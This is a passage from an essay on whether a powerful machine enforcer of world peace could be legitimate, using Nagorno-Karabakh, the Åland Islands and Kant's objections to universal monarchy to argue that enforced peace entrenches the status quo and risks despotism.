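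In 1969 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung distinguished negative peace, the absence of organised violence, from positive peace, which also requires the absence of structural injustice. Structural injustice, in his sense, is harm that results from how a society is arranged, even if nobody attacks anyone. Galtung counts a death from tuberculosis as a form of violence if the medicine to cure it exists. The economist Kenneth Boulding objected that this use of the word is too broad, since poverty and war have different causes and need different remedies. Even so, the distinction helps to show that an enforcer that only stopped wars would leave structural injustice in place.

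Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that Soviet leaders placed inside Azerbaijan, although most of its people were Armenian. As the Soviet Union collapsed, the Armenians there declared independence, which no state recognised. About 30,000 people died in the war that followed. By the ceasefire of 1994, Armenian forces controlled most of the region and large areas around it, and more than half a million Azerbaijanis had fled. Azerbaijan retook much of this land in 2020, in a war that killed about 7,000 people, and seized the rest in a short offensive in September 2023. More than 100,000 Armenians, almost everyone still living in the region, then fled.

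An enforcer could have prevented much of this killing, which is a strong argument in its favour. But if it had forbidden anyone to change control of territory by force, the result would have depended on when enforcement began.

| Enforcement begins | Control that it protects | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Azerbaijani rule | The region's Armenians, who wanted independence |
| 1995 | Armenian rule | More than half a million displaced Azerbaijanis |
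| 2024 | Azerbaijani rule | More than 100,000 displaced Armenians |

A rule that protected internationally recognised borders would always have favoured Azerbaijan. In 1995 the enforcer would have had to drive out the Armenian forces, and perhaps the population they were protecting.

An enforced peace tends to preserve the status quo, even if the enforcer is impartial. If A holds a territory worth 1 and B could expect to gain 0.4 by fighting for it, A must offer B at least 0.4 to avoid a war. Once an enforcer will stop any attack, A can keep the whole territory, whether or not B's claim is just. The same protection would help a weak state keep its territory against a strong state with a bad claim, but it would not help people who had already lost their homes.

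### What peaceful change would require

An enforcer that prevented war would have to give states and peoples another way to change unjust arrangements. States' own attempts to provide one have been weak. The League of Nations could advise its members to reconsider outdated treaties, but this never led to a treaty being revised. International mediators worked on the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict for almost three decades but could not compel either side to accept a settlement.

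A stronger system would need to hear claims from peoples as well as governments. Only states can bring cases at the International Court of Justice, so the Karabakh Armenians could not have sued for independence there. The system would also need the power to change legal rights, because a court that only applied existing law would usually favour whoever already held the legal title, however they had obtained it.

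A remedy can leave the border where it is. In 1921 the League left the Åland Islands under Finnish rule, although most islanders spoke Swedish and wanted to join Sweden. In return, Finland guaranteed their language and self-government, and the islands remained free of military bases. Both countries accepted the result. Other remedies include compensation, a right for refugees to return, and a local vote. A vote requires a decision about who may take part, which can be hard. In Nagorno-Karabakh, including the Azerbaijanis who had fled could have changed the result.

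The enforcer could make the losing side comply, which earlier attempts at peaceful change could not do. But a body that can redraw borders and order one people to give land to another is close to a world government. An enforcer with narrow powers would leave existing injustices in place, and correcting them would require much wider powers and a much stronger claim to use them.

### Kant's objections to a universal monarchy

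Kant feared that a universal monarchy's laws would lose force as its territory grew, and that it would become a soulless despotism. Machines could mostly solve the first problem. The same system could run in Lima and Lagos, receive reports from both within a second, and hold more information about local conditions than a distant official could. Today's models do not yet apply rules consistently, since their advice about a nuclear strike can change with the language in which a question is asked. Better engineering could probably fix that.

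Despotism would remain a danger, because it does not depend on distance. An enforcer that defined aggression, decided who was guilty and punished them would be despotic in Kant's sense even if every decision was right, because it would both make the law and execute it.

Rule by a machine might also be soulless in a more literal sense than Kant intended. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that automated rule becomes "governance by no one" if it offers no reasons, no identifiable author and no real chance to have a decision reconsidered. *Public Conception of Political Authority* argues that a legitimate authority must not only benefit its citizens but also act in their name, under rules that reflect their perspective. By that standard, a benevolent machine could do a great deal for people and still lack legitimate authority.

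Kant expected a universal monarchy to collapse eventually. A machine that could keep its laws strong everywhere and outlast its founders would answer his first objection, that laws weaken as a state expands, but it would also remove the hope that such a regime would end.

The best way to answer the fear of despotism would be to limit the machine to carrying out court judgments, like a police force under a constitution. Elected representatives would write the rules, and human judges would hear the evidence and decide who had broken them. But states would first have to create a legislature and courts that rivals trusted, which they have never managed to do on a world scale, and they would still have to ensure that a machine stronger than all of them obeyed.
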